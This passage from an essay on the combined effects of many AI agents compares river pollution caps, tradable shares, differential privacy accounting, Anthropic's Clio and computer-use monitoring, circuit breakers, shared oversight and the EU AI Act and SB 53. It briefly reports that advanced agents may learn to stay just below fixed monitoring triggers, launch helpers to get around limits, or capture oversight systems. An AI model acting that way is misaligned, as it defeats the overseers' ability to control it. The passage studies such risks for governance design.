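US law already caps totals for polluted rivers and lakes. Under the Clean Water Act, a state works out how much of a pollutant the water can absorb and divides that amount among the sources, according to the EPA's *Developing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.) The equation is

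total maximum daily load = point sources + other sources + margin of safety

According to the EPA, point sources are those covered by a federal permit programme, such as wastewater treatment plants and large livestock operations. The second term covers everything else, including naturally occurring pollution. According to *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, the law requires the margin to "take into account any lack of knowledge", and officials can do this by reserving an amount that nobody may use.

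Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might allow a sewage works 45 kilograms and a food factory 20, expect 25 from farms and natural sources, and keep 10 in reserve. If another factory opens, the total stays at 100, so the new factory's share has to come from another source's share or from the reserve.

The EPA says that the shares of point sources generally take effect through permits. The figure for other sources is only an estimate, which can range from fairly accurate to "gross allotments" under the federal definitions reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. If farms and natural sources actually release 40 kilograms, the river receives 105, even though both permit holders comply.

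The owner of a public database would have a similar problem. The owner could give each registered account a share, but some requests may be anonymous. Wikimedia, for example, couldn't identify the senders of about a third of its API requests. The owner would have to estimate the anonymous traffic and subtract it before dividing the rest among the accounts.

New sources are harder to accommodate under a shared limit on AI instances than under one on river pollution. The federal definitions let a state set aside shares for future sources, and the Wisconsin Administrative Code has a separate term, "new discharge", for a source that began after the EPA approved the total and has no share of it. Officials can deal with new factories one at a time, but new AI instances start constantly, so the shares have to adjust without anyone reviewing each one.

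### Dividing the total among agents

Suppose the reservoir's owner lets the households' agents draw 20 million litres a day in total. With a million households, an equal share is 20 litres. If the number of households doubles, the owner halves the share to 10 litres, so the total stays the same.

The shares have to belong to households, because if every instance gets one, a household can double its water by starting a second instance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, discusses this danger for any scheme that gives users equal shares, and suggests requiring proof that an account belongs to a unique person. Some existing systems ask verified people to vouch for newcomers, and another scans the user's iris, which seems excessive for allocating lawn water.

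Equal shares also don't account for how much water each household needs. Suppose half the gardens are large and half are small. The day's first litre is worth 5 cents to the owner of a large garden and 3 cents to the owner of a small one, and each further litre is worth a tenth of a cent less. With 20 litres each, one household of each type together get water worth $1.20. If they can trade, the owner of the small garden sells 10 litres to the other household at 2 cents a litre. Each household gains 5 cents, and their water is worth $1.30 in total.

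The reservoir's owner could instead charge everyone 2 cents a litre. Households would buy water until another litre was worth less than that, so they would end up with the same amounts as after trading. The results differ when the number of households doubles:

| Rule | Litres for a large and a small garden, 1 million households | The same, 2 million households | Total drawn by 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
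| Equal shares | 20 and 20 | 10 and 10 | 20 million |
| Tradable shares | 30 and 10 | 20 and 0 | 20 million |
| Fixed price of 2 cents | 30 and 10 | 30 and 10 | 40 million |

With tradable shares, buyers bid the price up to 3 cents. An owner who sets the price has to notice the growth and raise the price, and the reservoir loses 20 million litres a day until then. The reservoir's owner has 500 days to react, but a server could fail before anyone changed the price. However, a household that pays for every litre gains nothing by starting more agents, so the owner doesn't need to check who is a real person.

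In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose charging agents for burdens they place on others. Their example is a shared database that agents fill with near-copies of existing entries, which makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone. An agent would pay a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for a new, verifiable one. They also consider a very small tax on every interaction between agents to discourage floods of cheap requests, though they warn that the tax has its own risks.

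A fee for redundancy could deter the first report of a bug at curl as well as the duplicates, because senders can't tell whether theirs is the first. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that redundancy is sometimes useful.

Prices favour people with more money. To address this, *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, no user would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

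None of these rules protects anything the total doesn't measure. If the owner restricts the reservoir, some agents may turn to garden wells, which may take groundwater that feeds the streams supplying the reservoir. The reservoir would then lose water even though its meter showed full compliance.

### Adding up small losses of privacy

An owner could also keep a running total of the agents' effects and refuse further requests once it reaches a limit. The total is easy to calculate for quantities such as litres of water. For effects that are harder to add, the best existing model is differential privacy, where computer scientists have proved exact rules for adding up small losses of privacy.

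Suppose a hospital answers researchers' questions about its patients, such as how many have diabetes, and adds a small random error to each answer. The errors should make it hard to tell whether any particular patient is in the database. The privacy loss is at most *ε* if, for every set of possible answers,

P(answer | patient included) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(answer | patient left out) + *δ*

and the same is true with the two databases swapped. Here *δ* is a small allowance, which can be zero. With *ε* at 0.001 and *δ* at zero, including the patient changes the probability of any answer by only about 0.1%. Armstrong and Levinstein's ideal observer makes a similar comparison between worlds with the AI on and off.

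The losses add up as the hospital answers more questions. Under basic composition, *k* answers have a total loss of at most *kε*, which is the same bound as *N* × *ε*. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) credits this rule to Dwork and colleagues and lists more than a dozen later papers on composition theorems. For a million answers with a loss of 0.001 each, the bound is 1,000, which is far too large to protect anyone.

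A stronger rule, advanced composition, appears in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024). If the hospital accepts a small extra allowance *δ*′, the total loss is at most

*ε*′ = *ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*′)) + *kε*(*e*^*ε* − 1)

For the same million answers, with *δ*′ at one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.00, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 1,000. A tighter bound in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives about 5.8.

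The improvement comes from the same square-root effect seen when independent errors are added together. Random error makes the patient's presence look slightly more likely in some answers and slightly less likely in others, so most of this evidence cancels. The rule holds even if a hostile researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

A total of 6.3 still gives weak protection, because it allows some answers to be more than 500 times as likely with the patient as without. With the total limited to 1, the hospital could answer 1,000 questions under the basic rule and nearly 34,000 under the advanced one.

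A similar account of AI agents' impact would lack most of what makes these rules work. Privacy loss has one definition for every question, and the hospital controls it by choosing the size of the random error. Impact has no agreed unit, and the measures researchers have proposed don't add reliably, as the 20 vases example showed.

Even the basic rule requires the random errors to be independent. Suppose the hospital publishes a random digit, then adds it to a patient's secret digit and publishes the last digit of the sum. Each published number is completely random and reveals nothing on its own, so each has a privacy loss of zero, but anyone with both can subtract one from the other and learn the secret. The composition rules don't apply because both numbers depend on the same random digit. Alice and Bob's coordinates combine in much the same way. Copies of one model share far more than a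 random digit, so we can't assume that their impacts add up safely, let alone that they mostly cancel.

The hospital also controls all access to its data and can refuse the next question. If a patient has records at two hospitals, each can stop answering at a loss of 1 while the patient's total loss reaches 2. AI companies would have the same problem if each tracked only its own agents' effects on a shared database.

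Lost privacy can't be restored, so the total in the hospital's account can only grow. An account of impact would have to treat water, which the streams replace, differently from a payment that nobody can reverse. The Dutch programme's record of the remaining nitrogen allowance shows that a running account can work in practice for a single substance, as long as the allowance is sound.

### Looking for patterns across conversations

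A developer can check its own model's records for harm that adds up across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built partly for this purpose. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. In ordinary research, the system discards groups that come from too few accounts and removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see the groups without reading the conversations.

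Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at the same rate.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find a set of accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude.

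These cases show that a developer can find patterns that checking one conversation at a time would miss. But in the keyword case somebody was running the accounts together, which isn't true of a million households. In the reservoir case, Clio would probably report a large, innocent-looking group about watering gardens. From the group's size, the developer could estimate roughly how many agents were watering gardens, but not how many shared a reservoir, because Clio doesn't support analysis by location, a restriction meant to protect users.

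Clio also analyses only conversations and can't measure their effects in the world, so it could count requests to water a garden but not the litres of water used. It misses rare events and covers only Anthropic's service. The published results exclude business customers, although Anthropic runs Clio on some of their traffic for safety investigations.

Anthropic built another system for agents that operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one click looks the same in both cases. So the system examines many interactions together. A model first summarizes each one in a few hundred tokens, so that hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt.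 The model then describes the overall pattern and flags possible harm for human review.

Staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues reported was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. The method usually combines the interactions of one user, so it is better at detecting a million clicks by one person than the same number spread across a million people.

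Monitoring also reduces privacy. Clio's descriptions are free text, which Tamkin and colleagues say makes formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply. They rely on several layers of protection and on tests. In one test on 5,000 conversations, no group's description contained private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone could extract private information from such descriptions. A minimum group size, for example, protects a user only if the other accounts in the group are genuine.

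Neither system punishes anyone automatically. People review the findings first, which protects innocent users but makes the method too slow for an overloaded server.

### Slowing and stopping agents

The operator of a server can act within seconds and doesn't need to know which model sent a request. A server that can answer 50,000 requests a second can refuse the rest. But if 100,000 new requests arrive each second and the agents immediately resend the refused ones, the server receives 150,000 requests in the next second and 200,000 in the one after. So the operator also has to make agents wait before trying again, and wait longer after each refusal.

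It is better to avoid the rush by staggering the requests. If a million agents each check the database at nine o'clock, they send 20 seconds' worth of requests at once. If each picks a random moment between nine and ten, the server receives about 278 requests a second. Staggering does almost no harm when a task can wait, and slower trading was one of the changes that helped in Kohli's simulated market. Staggering would not help the reservoir, because the agents would still draw the same amount of water over the day.

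*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends automatic circuit breakers for sudden failures. Software would monitor for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a resource. The response could range from higher charges or lower rate limits for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. The system would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

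Speed is the main reason to automate these checks. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading programs. US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A server can be overloaded even faster. If requests exceed its capacity by 50,000 a second, an operator who checks once a minute may find a backlog of three million.

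Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed trigger, for instance by spacing out their transactions. So they recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as auditors do with some of their tests. This makes sense for an emergency stop but not for an ordinary allowance, because a household's agent can't keep to a limit that the reservoir's owner won't disclose.

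A halt also does some harm. It might stop an agent that has cancelled a patient's old appointment but hasn't yet booked the new one. Somebody has to decide in advance which activity is essential, and the operator needs a way to stop and safely restart tasks that agents have passed to other agents. A halt cannot undo the kind of irreversible payment that Nagaraj and Lee studied.

### Testing whole groups

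Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment showed that testing copies one at a time can miss a large change in how a group performs. Baronchelli describes a related result from a game that rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as their partner. Groups settled on shared names, and a group could come to strongly prefer one name even when no agent showed that preference individually.

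Developers can learn a lot from groups much smaller than the real population. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.01, the total for a group of 100 has about twice the variance it would have if the copies were independent. About fifty such groups would usually be enough to detect the correlation, whereas an engineer with only two copies would need 40,000 days.

A tester with a fixed number of runs learns more by varying the situation than by running more copies of the same one. A thousand copies in one simulated day provide about as much information on average behaviour as 91 independent copies. If the shared errors change from day to day, a hundred copies on each of ten different days provide as much as about 500 independent copies. This suggests that a useful test doesn't require a million instances.

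*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which people could try out a rule or a decision and watch how different agents adapt to it. Such a simulation could reveal system-wide effects, but only if its designers had included the resource being harmed, such as a reservoir that the agents' combined use would drain.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that companies, researchers and regulators work together on supervised real-world pilots as the next step. They suggest settings such as a university campus's electricity grid and a farming district's water supply. The more such a pilot can affect the outside world, the more realistic it is and the more damage it can do, a trade-off that *Distributional AGI Safety* also describes.

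A developer can also release a model in stages, but has to measure the litres each copy draws and compare them with the supply, which would reveal the danger at any stage. With 100,000 copies at the original allowance of 100 litres, the streams replace everything the agents draw, so a developer who waited for signs of damage would see none and might go straight to a million copies.

Tests before release also can't include models that other companies haven't released yet, and a model's behaviour can change over time. GPT-6 Luna's choice between the two servers, for instance, changed considerably within two weeks. Repeating the tests after release would help but would add to the cost.

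### Who should run the checks

Suppose three companies each run agents that send a combined 20,000 requests a second to the same database, which can answer 50,000. Each company's records show a load of 40% of capacity, which looks safe. Only the database's owner can see that the total is 60,000, but the owner would need the companies to say which tasks could wait.

The two Google DeepMind papers propose oversight that would span companies. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, AI overseers would watch activity in real time, automated systems could freeze suspicious accounts or transactions, and human experts would handle the most complex and serious cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that several independent bodies should have the power to investigate and intervene. It focuses mainly on the risk that groups of agents might together reach the abilities of a general AI, but many of its measures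 would also work for a large number of simple agents.

Both papers call for agents to have identities that others can verify. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent to a legal owner, including agents created by other agents. If an agent launched helpers to get around its limit, their actions would then count toward the same owner's total. The records could also show when one company is behind what looks like a million users.

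On liability, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents as one legal entity, much like a company. This suits agents that divide a task among themselves, but not the households at the reservoir, who never formed a group and may not know of one another. A court would more naturally look to the developer that set the allowance or the owner that let everyone draw on the water.

Any central system also creates a new danger, because whoever controls the identities, the records and the power to halt agents could misuse them. Tomašev and colleagues list capture by powerful people or by the agents themselves as a critical weakness.

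Baronchelli rejects a single authority. He thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to give different institutions different powers, as markets do. He judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

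A division of powers suits the database. Its owner could cap the total number of requests and refuse any excess, the companies could report how many requests they expect to send, and an outside body could check the reports and settle disputes. The companies would have to share totals but not conversations. Ostrom's research on commons also suggests that whoever monitors the total should answer to the people who depend on the database, including users who have no agent.

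### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifically requires a developer to estimate the combined effect of all its instances on a shared resource. The AI Act comes closer because it requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its Recital 110 states that these risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

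The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from a model, allow a safety margin and keep monitoring the model after release. The appendices, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), list possible sources of risk, including the number of users, the ability to run many copies in parallel, and collusion or poor coordination with other AI systems.

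These assessments concern a model as a whole, so a company could hardly do one properly by considering only a single instance. But the legal definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can do tasks such as watering a garden. The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could assess all four thoroughly without estimating how much water or server capacity its agents use in total.

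California's law leaves out gradual harm more clearly. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If agents' small errors did $1,100 of damage to each of a million homes over a year, the total would be $1.1 billion, but no single incident would have caused it. A sudden failure of many agents at once might count as a single incident, but the law would cover it only if the model had also done something on the law's list, such as giving expert help with a chemical or biological weapon.

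Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards propose broader assessments of systemic risk that explicitly include collective harms, and better coordination between the AI Act and the EU's rules for online platforms. For the overloaded database, a collective assessment would have to find the total of 60,000 requests a second, which none of the three companies could calculate from its own records.
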